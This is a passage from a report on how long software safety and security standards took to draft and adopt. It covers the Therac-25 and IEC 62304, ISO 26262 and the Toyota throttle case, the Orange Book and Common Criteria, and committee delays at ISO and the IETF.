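Medicine has the most famous software accidents of the three fields. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. There were 11 of these machines in the United States and Canada, according to Feitelson's lecture slides on the case. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known cases of massive overdose between June 1985 and January 1987. The usual count is three deaths and three serious injuries.

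The Therac-25 had two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread out a weak electron beam, which treated the patient directly. In X-ray mode, a beam roughly a hundred times stronger struck a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the target in its path, it could burn through a patient in less than a second. The earlier Therac-20 had independent hardware that prevented this, but AECL relied on software in the Therac-25.

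A race condition, a fault that depends on the order of events, caused two accidents in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program missed a change made during that time. It moved the turntable to the electron position but kept the beam at X-ray strength. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". In the first accident, the operator, who was used to minor faults, pressed the key to proceed and gave the patient a second dose.

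A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program used a number to record whether it still had to check the turntable, with zero meaning that no check was necessary. Every pass through a set-up routine added one to this number, which returned to zero after 255, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. An operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment could turn on the beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

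According to SEBoK's *Medical Radiation*, from an online guide to systems engineering, one person at AECL wrote the software and left little documentation. The company tested it almost entirely as part of the complete machine. Its 1983 safety analysis included computer failures, but only those caused by hardware.

### How the maker and the FDA responded

AECL's managers did not believe the machine could overdose anyone. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a switch that reported the turntable's position. It modified the machines and claimed they were now at least 100,000 times safer. In December 1985, one of the modified machines burned a patient at the hospital in Yakima. Leveson and Turner found that people acknowledged this as a malfunction only after they understood the later accidents.

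After the first Tyler accident, AECL suggested that the patient might have had an electric shock, but an independent engineering firm found that the machine did not seem capable of giving one. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist worked out how to reproduce the fault, and AECL's engineers then reproduced it. AECL reported both accidents to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 15 April 1986. The company's first remedy was to tell hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor up the screen.

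The FDA declared the machine defective and ordered a corrective action plan, which AECL was still revising when the second Yakima accident occurred. In a letter reproduced in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, the FDA then wrote that it knew of at least two other software features that could expose patients to unnecessary radiation. It concluded that the turntable needed a hardware interlock, a device that would stop the beam unless the turntable was in position. The FDA and AECL settled the final plan in the summer of 1987, two years after the first overdose.

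Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so the record of how AECL developed the software is incomplete. Leveson and Turner say the accidents were unusual because they came from errors in the code, while most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, as in the chemical reactor above.

### From design controls to IEC 62304

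The accidents changed how the FDA dealt with software, and in 1991 it issued guidance for reviewing computer-controlled devices. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 was broader and mattered more for standards, because it let the FDA regulate how companies design devices. Its earlier rules had concentrated on manufacturing. The FDA published its design-control rules in October 1996, and they took effect on 1 June 1997.

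These rules require a company to plan its design work, write down what the device has to do, check the design against those requirements, validate software, and control later changes. The FDA justified the rules with statistics from its recall records. It had found that about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls from 1983 to 1989 came from the design. Single accidents like those in Tyler may have made the case easier to argue.

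The design-control rules did not explain in detail how to develop software. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, published a standard for this in 2001, and a joint group from the IEC and ISO used it as the basis for IEC 62304. The international version appeared in May 2006, about five years after the American one and 19 years after the last Therac-25 accident. By then, American device makers had been legally required to control software design for nine years. European aviation rules on machine learning may also take effect before there is an international standard for meeting them.

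IEC 62304 puts software in class A if its failure can't injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. The 2006 edition required companies to assume, when choosing the class, that the software would fail with a probability of 100%. They therefore didn't have to put a number on software reliability, a problem IEC 61508 handles through its lists of techniques. The 2006 edition also allowed a company to lower the class by one step if hardware controlled the risk. Software like the Therac-25's would have been in class C, and a hardware interlock of the kind the FDA demanded could have brought it down to class B.

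The European version became a harmonised standard in November 2008, when the EU's Official Journal cited it. That gives an adoption lag of two and a half years, although citation strongly encourages compliance without requiring it.

The committee amended IEC 62304 in 2015, mainly to cover software written before the standard existed and to refine the safety classes. A second edition would have extended the standard from medical devices to health software in general, but national committees rejected that draft in 2021, 15 years after the original was published, and the drafters had to start again.

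The standard also didn't end the habits behind the accidents. Looking back over 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) found that manufacturers of medical devices, aircraft and weapons still often replaced hardware safeguards with software.

### ISO 26262 and the needs of car makers

Car makers could have used IEC 61508, but it suited them badly. In its model, separate systems protect the "equipment under control", such as a reactor, whereas a car's brakes and steering are themselves the equipment. Its life cycle also calls for engineers to check a system after installing it on site, but a car maker must finish its checks before mass production. Ladkin mentions the complaint that the process industries had influenced IEC 61508 too heavily, and remarks that for a car "installation and commissioning" may mean sending it to a dealer.

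The German car industry had been working on a version of IEC 61508 for cars when an ISO working group first met in November 2005. ISO circulated a full draft of ISO 26262 for voting in mid-2009 and published the first nine parts in November 2011. A tenth part, containing guidelines, followed in 2012. Drafting took six years, less than half as long as IEC 61508. The group had the older standard to start from, and it only had to satisfy one industry, whose main companies sold similar products in the same markets.

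ISO 26262 replaces SILs with automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate each dangerous event on three scales:

- severity, from S1 for light injuries to S3 for life-threatening ones
- exposure, from E1 to E4, for how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous
- controllability, from C1 to C3, for how hard it would be for the driver and others to avoid harm

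The standard gives the result in a table, but adding the three numbers produces the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. If a car accelerates by itself in traffic, a crash could kill (S3), drivers are in traffic much of the time (E4), and few could react in time (C3), so the total is 10 and the function needs ASIL D. If the brakes could reliably overpower the engine, engineers might rate controllability at C2, which would lower the level to C. IEC 61508 has no direct equivalent of the controllability scale, because a refinery has no driver who might avoid the accident by steering.

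The first edition covered only passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The second, published in December 2018, added trucks, buses, motorcycles and guidance on semiconductors. EEJournal reported in 2017 that the second edition's final draft did not mention autonomous vehicles. In 2019 ISO addressed some of the problems of these vehicles in a separate document, which covers cases where a system works as designed but interprets the road incorrectly. Here too, the newest technology was covered in its own document while the main standard grew more slowly.

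### What Toyota changed

On 28 August 2009 a Toyota-made Lexus accelerated out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing all four people in it. Investigators found that a floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Over the following months Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because of floor mats and sticking pedals, and many drivers and lawyers also suspected the electronic throttle.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA to examine it. NASA's engineers reviewed more than 280,000 lines of code and reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that would explain the large, unintended throttle openings. They added that this did not prove that no such fault existed.

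A jury in Oklahoma took a different view of a 2007 crash involving a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, testified that corrupted memory could stop the program task that controlled the throttle, and that the car's safeguards might not catch it. In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The verdict doesn't settle the technical question, because a civil jury decides which explanation is more likely, and the experts could not show that the fault had occurred in that crash.

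The Toyota scandal can't have prompted ISO 26262. By the time of the Lexus crash near San Diego, the working group had been meeting for nearly four years and its full draft was already out for voting. NHTSA had looked into complaints about Toyota throttles as early as 2004, so some members may have known of the issue from the start, but the poor fit of IEC 61508 is enough to explain the project. There is also no sign that the scandal sped up the last two years of work. The 61508 Association lists an unnamed "automotive fatality" of 2009 among incidents that it links to poor management of functional safety. If this is the Lexus crash, it is a poor example of a software failure, because the cause was a trapped floor mat.

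The scandal had more effect on lawmakers. In 2012 Congress told NHTSA to examine whether passenger cars needed safety standards for their electronic systems. The agency asked for comments in 2014 and discussed ISO 26262 in its request, but it did not make the standard mandatory. Car makers instead contractually require their suppliers to follow it. These contracts are private and started at different times, so the adoption lag has no exact value.

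### The three timelines

The sector standards formed faster than the general one, which fits the distinction between developing ideas and agreeing on existing ones. IEC 61508 had to establish what a safety integrity level was and gain acceptance in a dozen industries. IEC 62304 and ISO 26262 started from earlier documents. The five and six years they took are therefore a fair guide only for a committee that has a comparable text to adapt.

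The accidents had their clearest effects on regulators. The FDA demanded a hardware interlock for the Therac-25 within months of the last overdose, and Congress ordered a study of car electronics within three years of the Lexus crash. The standards committees kept to schedules they had set for other reasons. These three cases suggest a tendency but are too few to establish a rule.

| Milestone | IEC 61508 (industry) | IEC 62304 (medicine) | ISO 26262 (cars) |
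|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Computers taking over safety functions; HSE booklet in 1981 | No single event; Therac-25 overdoses in 1985–87 and FDA studies of recalls | More electronics in cars and the poor fit of IEC 61508; no exact date |
| Start of formal work | September 1985 (task group) | Exact date uncertain; AAMI's 2001 standard was the basis | November 2005 |
| First publication | 1998 (four parts) and 2000 (three parts) | May 2006 | November 2011 |
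| Drafting time | About 13 years to the first parts, nearly 15 to the full set | About 5 years from the American text | 6 years |
| First binding demand | No exact date; HSE used it to judge compliance by 2008 | November 2008 (EU citation, which is not a strict demand) | No exact date; contracts with suppliers |
| Routine certification | No exact date; TÜV was certifying to a German draft by 1995 | No reliable date | No reliable date |
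| Later editions | April 2010; final vote on part 1 of the third edition closed in November 2026 | Amendment in 2015; second edition rejected in 2021 | December 2018 |
| Part played by accidents | Influenced the content; no sign that one started the work | Changed FDA practice; indirect effect on the standard | Toyota came too late to start it, but prompted a review by Congress and NHTSA |

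## Timing security evaluation: from the Ware report to the Common Criteria

Security evaluation began because the US Department of Defense wanted to run secret and ordinary work on the same computers, and nobody could show that this was safe. There had been no incident like the Therac-25 overdoses or the Lexus crash. The department's first study of the problem started in October 1967, and it published the Orange Book, its criteria for judging commercial systems, nearly 16 years later. The Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book and a European rival, took another 16 years.

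### One computer, several levels of secrecy

In the 1960s, operating systems began giving each person's program a short turn, so that many people at distant terminals could share one expensive computer. Until then, defence agencies had protected secrets by running jobs in batches inside a locked vault. On a shared computer, a secret file could be in memory at the same time as a stranger's program.

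The Military Airlift Command had a typical version of the problem, according to Lipner. It mostly carried unclassified cargo and passengers, but occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 it wanted to plan the classified missions on its new mainframes while people without security clearances used the same machines. An Air Force computing centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to work on a system that held Top Secret data.

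Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation chaired the task force that began work in 1967. In his preface to the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), Ware traced the project to undramatic events in the spring and summer of 1967. The government was buying more shared computers, contractors and military commanders were worried about securing them, and a group of security administrators had sent in a paper asking for action.

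A breach of a classified system might have stayed secret, so the lack of a public disaster doesn't prove that there had been no breach. But Schaefer recalls that his research laboratory saw no computer security problem at the time. In the mid-1980s, as the Defense Department prepared to make the Orange Book mandatory, more than one agency still wanted to keep it optional, arguing that there was "no validated computer security threat".

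Ware's task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal over protected lines, but not an open system with uncleared users. The task force asked the Defense Department to relax its total ban on using shared computers for classified work so that people could gain experience with them.

The task force also said that an organisation to certify systems was needed immediately. The department opened its Computer Security Center, within the National Security Agency (NSA), in 1981. Few people could have pressed for the center sooner, because the department had classified the report as Confidential. Ware's group said that the report contained nothing that couldn't be found in a well-stocked technical library, but feared that readers would take it for official policy. RAND reissued the report, the Defense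 Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1979), publicly in the same month that Nibaldi's proposed criteria came out.

### The malicious user

The *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the report of an Air Force panel that met six times that year. The panel concentrated on the threat that a hostile user who could write programs might change the operating system and switch off its controls. Closed systems had avoided this threat because everyone inside them was trusted. Designers of commercial systems had dismissed it as unrealistic, so their controls guarded only against accidents and errors.

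Teams of specialists, known as tiger teams, had been trying to break into such systems, and the panel knew of no team that had failed. It did not want to rely on more of these tests because their results depended on the team's skill. If a team failed to get in, the panel wrote, the system's security was unknown. Butler and Finelli later made a similar argument about software reliability. The panel instead proposed a small, fully analysable mechanism for checking every access, which became the basis of the Orange Book.

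The panel argued on economic grounds that agencies were paying for separate computers and for clearing all their staff to the highest level of secrecy on a machine. It estimated that its research programme might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified computers by 20% to 40%. It also thought Ware's report might have done harm by listing criteria that were necessary but not sufficient for security.

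Without a public disaster, researchers tried to create demand for security themselves. Schaefer worked at the System Development Corporation, which offered to break into clients' computers, hoping they would then pay for proper repairs. Some clients refused to believe the results until they watched a remote user take over their system. They then wanted a quick patch and told the company to keep the remaining flaws secret. The patches usually introduced new flaws. Security flaws were much easier to keep secret than a refinery explosion, which may be one reason security had less political support than safety.

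### A scale for purchasing officers

Once the Defense Department had decided to judge commercial products instead of specifying its own, it needed a scale for rating them. Work on one began at a workshop in Miami Beach in November 1978, whose proceedings the National Bureau of Standards published as *Audit and Evaluation of Computer Security II*. A panel there proposed eight separate measures of confidence, covering areas such as hardware, testing and the detection of misuse, but offered no method for evaluating a product against them. Nibaldi's 1979 proposal put everything on a single scale.

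The question came up again in 1982, when a group at the new Center was drafting the Orange Book. Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE proposed that developers choose requirements from a menu to suit each use. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, replied that military purchasing officers were experts in buying but not in comparing security designs, so they needed a short ordered scale and a list of rated products.

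Schell won, so a product had to meet every requirement of its class. Schaefer says that KVM/370, a system designed for the highest class, would have received a D, the lowest grade, despite its strong design. It ran several virtual machines on one computer, and its security core couldn't distinguish between two people using the same virtual machine. It therefore lacked the individual accountability that even a modest class required.

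The group planned to publish the final version of the Orange Book in October 1982, five months after the first draft. Comments on the draft filled file drawers, and some turned into lobbying by developers who wanted a good rating for their products. The book came out ten months late. Evaluators were already examining products against the drafts, so vendors faced changing requirements throughout that period.

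Although evaluations had already exposed problems, managers then refused to change the text for more than two years because they feared new wording would disrupt talks with the armed services about adopting it. Schaefer describes defending criteria the staff knew to be flawed as "a painful and bitter pill". The slow adoption therefore delayed both the criteria's binding force and their correction.

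### What C2, B1 and A1 required

The table gives the main additions at each class and the number of evaluations in Lipner's record for 1984 to 1998.

| Class | Main additions | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records what each user does and clears old data before reusing storage | 32 |
| B1 | The system labels files by secrecy and enforces the labels | 28 |
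| B2 | The labels cover everything users can reach, and makers look for hidden channels | 6 |
| B3 | The maker separates the security core from all other code | 5 |
| A1 | The maker specifies the design mathematically and verifies it against a security model | 4 |

C2 relied on discretionary control, in which the people who control a file decide who else may use it. Records of each person's actions let an administrator trace misuse to an individual. Clearing old data kept the remains of someone else's deleted file out of a new one.

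B1 added mandatory control, which users cannot override. Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance runs a program that a spy has secretly altered. The program has the analyst's access rights, so on a C2 system it can, without breaking any rule, copy a Top Secret file into one the spy can read. A B1 system blocks the copy, because a program working at Top Secret may not write to a file that people with lower clearances can read.

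The same rule can stop the analyst from sending a harmless reply to a colleague with a lower clearance. Designers therefore had to let some trusted programs break it, which weakened the mathematical case that the whole system was secure.

Even with labels, two programs can communicate indirectly. One fills the disk to signal a 1 and frees space to signal a 0, and the other, at a lower security level, checks how much space is left. B2 required developers to look for such covert channels.

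According to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), A1 gave users the same protection as B3 but more assurance, meaning stronger grounds for believing that the protection works. The maker had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the system's top-level design, then use verification techniques to show that the design satisfied the model. A1 did not require proof that the program code was correct. Drafts had included a class A2 that did, but the final version omitted it because nobody could yet meet it.

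Staff at the Center described B1 as mandatory control with "training wheels". They expected vendors to start at C2, move quickly to B1, and then do the serious work at B2 and above.

### RACF and the growth of unwritten rules

The 1982 draft had named RACF, a product that added access controls to IBM's mainframe operating system, as a candidate for a C2 rating, so IBM had reason to expect one. In 1984 the Center gave RACF a C1 instead, and no other product ever received a C1.

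Lipner and Schaefer disagree about the reason. Lipner recalls discussions about RACF's failure to clear old data. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the system down too much. Schaefer says the problem was that customers could turn off the audit records. Both may be right, since Lipner found no document giving the official reason. A competing product, ACF2, did clear old data and earned a C2 rating at about the same time.

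The RACF case shows that informal understandings between vendors and drafters did not carry over into the evaluations. The drafters had removed their examples of real products from the Orange Book before publication, so evaluators had only its wording to work from. On Lipner's account, IBM should have seen the problem by reading the Orange Book, so this was not a case of evaluators inventing a rule.

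That wording left many questions open. C2 required access controls on "named objects", such as files, but evaluators and vendors disagreed about whether the term covered a channel for passing messages between programs. They also had to decide how far the log-in and audit rules applied to operators who worked beside the machine and could handle its disks. The authors often gave different answers when evaluators asked them what a term meant.

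The Center began to treat its interpretations as precedents that later evaluations had to follow. Schaefer says these interpretations always seemed to add requirements, and calls the result "criteria creep". An evaluator wrote in a 1988 online discussion that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluators felt might be relevant.

The demand for design documents is a better example of an added requirement than RACF. At C2, the Orange Book required little more than a general account of how the system protected information and a description of the interfaces between its parts. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted much fuller documents, arguing that they couldn't otherwise understand a product well enough to judge it. Their concern was reasonable, but vendors hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use.

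Some interpretations took years, so a vendor might have to choose an architecture before learning whether evaluators would accept it. A few vendors abandoned products because the hardware became obsolete during evaluation. Even a successful evaluation covered a version several releases behind the one on sale. The Center later created a programme to carry ratings over to new versions, but at first it applied only to the lower classes.

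Networking made the ratings still harder to use. When the National Research Council's committee was writing, no computer with an Orange Book rating had network software in its evaluated version. Many customers would connect their computers to a network, which formally voided the rating. A forecaster should therefore not assume that vendors knew what to build in August 1983, or that the criteria still fitted the products by the time they were rated.

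### "C2 by '92"

By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had been rated B2 or higher. Of the 76 evaluations through 1998, only 15 were at B2 or higher, and some of those were repeats.

Low demand was the main problem. Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-class evaluation of a major vendor's product in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, then gave it to a security consulting company instead of continuing to sell it. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and in a Navy experiment they proved almost unusable for military email. Schaefer says most of the Center's own office chiefs could not be persuaded to use products from its list.

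Purchasing rules caused trouble too. After Multics received its B2 rating, the Air Force tried to require B2 in a contract, but a purchasing officer refused because only one product could qualify, which made the requirement anticompetitive. At least one other buyer asked for an A2 system, a class that did not exist, so that the system would not become obsolete.

The Center eventually concentrated on the lower classes. A 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems by 1992, a goal known as "C2 by '92". The policy applied more widely than the Defense Department's 1985 order, but its target date was about nine years after the Orange Book appeared. That longer interval is the better guide for forecasting when a standard will bind most of a government's sensitive work.

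Vendors completed 24 evaluations from 1984 to 1991 and 52 from 1992 to 1998. The annual number peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the target date, and fell to three by 1998. Lipner thinks the policy worked, though partly by default. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so an agency would have found it hard to buy one without a rating.

### ITSEC and the Common Criteria

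The Center evaluated products only from US vendors. Other countries responded with their own schemes, so an American company selling in Europe might need a second evaluation and might have to show its designs to a foreign government.

France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain combined their work in the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria, or ITSEC. They circulated a draft in 1990, received hundreds of comments, and held a meeting on it in Brussels that September. The National Research Council did not expect a revised draft before mid-1991, but called the merger of the German and British approaches remarkably easy.

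ITSEC separated what a product does from how much confidence an evaluator has in it. Its functional classes F1 to F5 roughly matched the functions of C1 to B3, while F6 to F10 covered needs such as data integrity, availability and network security. The confidence levels ran from E0 to E6. Evaluators tested the product at E1, examined its source code by E3, and required formal models at E6.

A bank could therefore ask for ordinary access controls, protection against altered records, and moderate confidence. The Orange Book had no class for that combination and gave makers no credit for adding the protection for records. The National Research Council wanted future American criteria to move partway towards the European approach. It accepted that a few fixed classes made evaluations easier to repeat and spread development costs over more customers, but thought they misled inexperienced buyers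 into believing that a rating solved their security problem.

Talks on a common international scheme began in the early 1990s. Lipner dates the signing of the Common Criteria to 1999, so drafting took roughly six to nine years. The negotiators could draw on two complete sets of criteria and years of evaluations. ISO 26262's committee also started from an existing text and needed six years, but it didn't have to persuade governments to trust one another's evaluators.

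The Common Criteria adopted much of the menu approach that Schell had opposed. A vendor writes a "security target" stating what its product does, and may follow a protection profile, a list of requirements for a type of product. Evaluation assurance levels from EAL1 to EAL7 set how closely a laboratory examines the product. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, explains that a product on the approved list has met its own security claims but is not necessarily secure. Schaefer thinks this flexibility made products much harder to compare than they had been under the old classes.

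### The purchase rule of 2002

In 1997 the NSA and NIST formed a partnership, NIAP, to run American evaluations through commercial laboratories. In January 2000 a federal committee adopted a purchasing policy that took effect on 1 July 2002. It required agencies buying commercial security products for national security systems to choose ones evaluated under the international arrangement, the American scheme, or a separate government programme for cryptographic modules.

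Adoption therefore took about three years from the 1999 signing, including two and a half years' notice. The rule did not apply to products agencies already owned or to systems outside national security. Agencies could also defer compliance, case by case, when evaluated products did not meet their needs or use the latest technology. GAO found in 2006 that nobody had measured whether the evaluations were effective, and recommended that the partnership start doing so.

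The original need was still unmet 38 years after Ware's task force began. Route Fifty's *Red Hat, Sun aim for security certification* (2005) reported that the two companies were seeking EAL4 certification for their operating systems and hoped to offer desktop systems that worked across several levels of secrecy. Analysts still had a separate computer on their desks for each level.

### Why the United States gave up broad evaluations

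By 2005 some of the national bodies running the Common Criteria were questioning whether their evaluations worked. Independent researchers had been finding flaws in evaluated products as easily as in unevaluated ones. After considering alternatives, the members concluded that detailed examinations based on extensive design documentation brought no benefit.

In March 2014 NIAP announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would instead check specific features with narrowly defined tests. This ended the kind of evaluation central to the Orange Book, whose higher classes had required evaluators to examine a system's design and implementation in increasing depth.

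It also reversed the reasoning behind the original plan. The Anderson panel had turned to analyzing a system's design because tests could not show that the system would resist a malicious user. Tests still could not show this in 2014, but officials had found that evaluators' examinations of large commercial systems did not show it either, and tests of specific features were at least cheaper and easier to repeat.

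Evaluations of operating systems continued in this narrower form. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2015) requires functions such as cryptography and the protection of user data. Oracle had a version of its Linux system evaluated against the next edition of that profile and at EAL1, the lowest level, with an added requirement. Red Hat and Sun were seeking EAL4 a decade before the profile appeared. *Common Criteria Certificates*, the laboratory atsec's own list, includes a US certificate for Apple's macOS 26 under a protection profile in July 2026.

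European certifiers use profiles too, but the EU's scheme, EUCC, which builds on the Common Criteria, has kept the assurance levels. The EUCC certificates on atsec's list include one for a file eraser at EAL2+ in June 2026 and one for Nokia network equipment at EAL3+ in September. The plus sign means that the evaluation went beyond the level's basic requirements.

### Was the Orange Book worth it?

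Lipner concludes that "the negatives appear to outweigh the positives". He argues that government was too small a market to change how companies built their products, and that the scheme diverted researchers and vendors into mandatory security, excessive documentation, and access controls that customers never used. He had helped create the scheme himself, as a member of the Anderson panel and a reviewer of the Orange Book. He later built Microsoft's internal programme for secure software development, which may have made him more sympathetic to letting companies improve their own methods.

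He does credit the scheme with some gains. It showed that governments could evaluate commercial products, and it made vendors pay attention to security. Most major vendors sought C2 ratings, and the features that C2 required are now common. The scheme also eventually led to international cooperation. By the time he wrote, 17 countries carried out Common Criteria evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

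Schaefer is more favourable. He believes vendors would not have built trusted systems without a published standard, and he prefers the Orange Book's fixed classes to the criteria that followed. He mainly blames the slow interpretations and a shortage of experienced evaluators. Yet he found that almost nobody was using commercial systems with protection equal to the old B2 or A1 products.

The evidence supports Lipner's view that the Orange Book failed in its main goal of creating a market for systems that could safely mix levels of secrecy. Few systems were evaluated at the high classes, and analysts had rows of computers on their desks. The Orange Book's effect on ordinary products is harder to judge. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the C2 features anyway, and the rise in evaluations after 1992 shows only that vendors sought ratings, not that their products became harder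 to attack.

International recognition is the clearest gain, although it has limits. In 1991 staff at the NSA and its evaluation centre told the National Research Council's committee that countries might accept one another's ratings up to about B1, but no higher. *BAE Systems STOP OS Secure Application Platform Achieves Common Criteria EAL 4+* (2012), a vendor's announcement in Dark Reading, described EAL 4+ as the highest level that international agreements recognised. STOP OS descended from SCOMP, one of the few systems ever rated A1.

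The Anderson panel's idea of a small core that experts can examine thoroughly is still used in specialised products. Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* (2008) describes an operating system, already in use on the B-1B bomber, that divides a computer into partitions and lets them interact only in ways its designers allow. In April 2026 a separation kernel, a core program built for the same purpose, received an EUCC certificate at EAL4+.

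## Explaining the delays: how committees draft and what makes a standard binding

The first editions described so far took between 20 months and 13 years to draft. Another six weeks to three years usually passed before a regulator recognised the document or a buyer began to require it. Committees are responsible for the drafting time but have little control over the later wait, which depends on governments, customers and insurers.

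### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC develop standards in six stages under shared rules. Course notes from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, show that more people have to agree as the draft advances: first the experts in a working group, then the committee, then the national members.

| Stage | Document | Who has to agree | What happens if they don't |
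|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | The committee's members | The proposal fails or goes back to its author |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in the working group | They keep drafting, or the project ends |
| Committee | Committee draft | The whole committee | The draft goes back to the working group, or the project ends |
| Enquiry | Draft international standard | National members, in a 12-week vote | The draft goes back to the committee |
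| Approval | Final draft | National members, in a two-month vote | The draft goes back to the committee |
| Publication | International standard | No further vote | |

Under the current rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), national bodies have six weeks to appoint experts to a new working group, which must meet within 12 weeks. The experts act in a personal capacity, but countries cast the later votes, so a draft that every expert in the working group supports can still be voted down.

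ISO approves an enquiry draft if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose 30 participating countries and five others vote. If 21 of the 30 vote yes, the draft passes the first test with 70%. But even if the other five also vote yes, the nine votes against make up 25.7% of the 35 cast, so the draft fails by one vote.

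A country that votes no must give technical reasons, according to Standard Norge, while a country that votes yes can't attach conditions. A country that likes most of a draft but needs a particular change therefore has a reason to vote no. ISO and the IEC jointly produced IEC 62304, the medical software standard whose second edition national committees rejected in 2021. Joint drafts carry another risk because they must pass a separate ballot in each organisation. If a draft fails in one, the committees may end up working separately.

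Voting takes little time. The third edition of IEC 61508 took 49 months to go from its October 2022 draft to the end of the final vote on part 1, and voting accounted for at most about five of those months. The committee spent most of the rest dealing with comments and rewriting the text.

An ISO draft that receives no negative votes at the enquiry stage can skip the final vote and go straight to publication, according to *ISO project development flowchart* from NFPA, an American fire-safety organisation. Skipping the vote saves only about a month in ISO's planning chart, which allows about five months for the final vote and publication, and about four for publication alone.

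ISO has offered a default schedule of three years for developing a standard and an accelerated one of two. ISO 26262, the car standard, took six years, and IEC 61508 took 13. The comparison is a little unfair, because ISO's schedules start when members approve the proposal and so exclude feasibility studies like the one that began IEC 61508.

Projects that miss their limit dates risk cancellation. ISO and IEC also tell committee secretariats that if a project is far behind schedule or lacks support, they should propose cancelling it or publishing a different kind of document. Failed efforts are hard to find partly because a draft meant to become a standard may instead come out as a technical report or disappear from the work programme.

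### What slowed the internet's committees

The best measurements of what happens between votes come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards computers use to communicate over the internet. For *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. The IETF requires "rough consensus", which each group's chair judges and which usually means support from well over half of the active participants.

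The internet became commercial during those years. People from private companies made up about half of the IETF's participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. Microsoft and AOL submitted rival proposals for instant messaging while competing for its users. Cisco clashed with two start-ups over wireless access points.

A new standard took 774 days on average from first submission to final revision, and that time rose by 49 days a year. The technology was also becoming more complicated and the groups busier, so the increase doesn't show that commercial interests caused it.

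Simcoe compared the IETF's standards with its informational and experimental documents. These go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but the IETF doesn't endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If workload or complexity caused all the delay, both kinds of document should have slowed equally as a group became more commercial.

He measured how commercial a group was by its "suit-to-beard ratio", his term for the share of messages on its mailing list that came from company addresses. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the comparison documents. A rise of 30 points, about the change during the 1990s, therefore added roughly eight months.

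The size of the effect depends on the method. Comparing documents only within the same working group gives 5.4 days per point, and correcting for drafts that might have changed track gives 12.3. Over 30 points, the effect ranges from about five months to a year. It was strongest for applications such as messaging, where companies had products to protect, and weak or absent in the most established parts of the network.

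Commercial conflict probably accounts for less than half of the slowdown, though. The comparison documents also took 31 days longer each year, and presumably nobody was holding them up to protect a product. This suggests that workload, harder subjects and slow reviews mattered more than the fights participants remember.

The main estimates leave out the drafts that had expired or were still unfinished, about 40% of the total, which is the problem of missing and open cases described in the first section. When Simcoe included them, using the wording of each first draft to estimate whether its authors wanted a standard, commercial groups were still slower. The finding is fairly solid for the IETF, but it concerns standards that make products work together. Safety standards create winners and losers in a different way, mainly by costing some companies more than others. For example, plant owners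 feared that IEC 61508 would force them to rebuild.

### When waiting is worthwhile

Some delay is useful because proposals improve. In Simcoe's model, each committee member sponsors a design, and everyone must accept the winner. If nobody cared whose design won, members would keep meeting as long as the expected improvement outweighed the drawbacks of another round.

A private gain from having its design chosen can lead a company to hold out too long. Suppose another round would improve the standard by an amount worth 2 to each company but cost each of them 3. They should stop. But suppose one company would earn an extra 20 if the committee chose its design, and another round gives it a 10% chance of that. The round is then worth 2 + 2 = 4 to that company, which is more than the cost of 3, so it holds out.

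The other members could pay the holdout slightly more than 1 to give in. Standards bodies discourage cash payments, partly because they fear breaking competition law, so members have to offer technical compromises or cheap patent licences instead. In the model, committees wait too long only when members have private stakes and lack an easy way to compensate the losers. Academic and non-profit authors, who have fewer concessions to offer, waited three to six months longer for their standards.

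The type of compromise determines whether the extra waiting produces a better document. A longer search should find a better design if competition law is the only obstacle to a deal. But if members settle by adding everyone's favourite option, the standard can be both late and worse. IEC 61508's annex of alternative methods was this kind of compromise.

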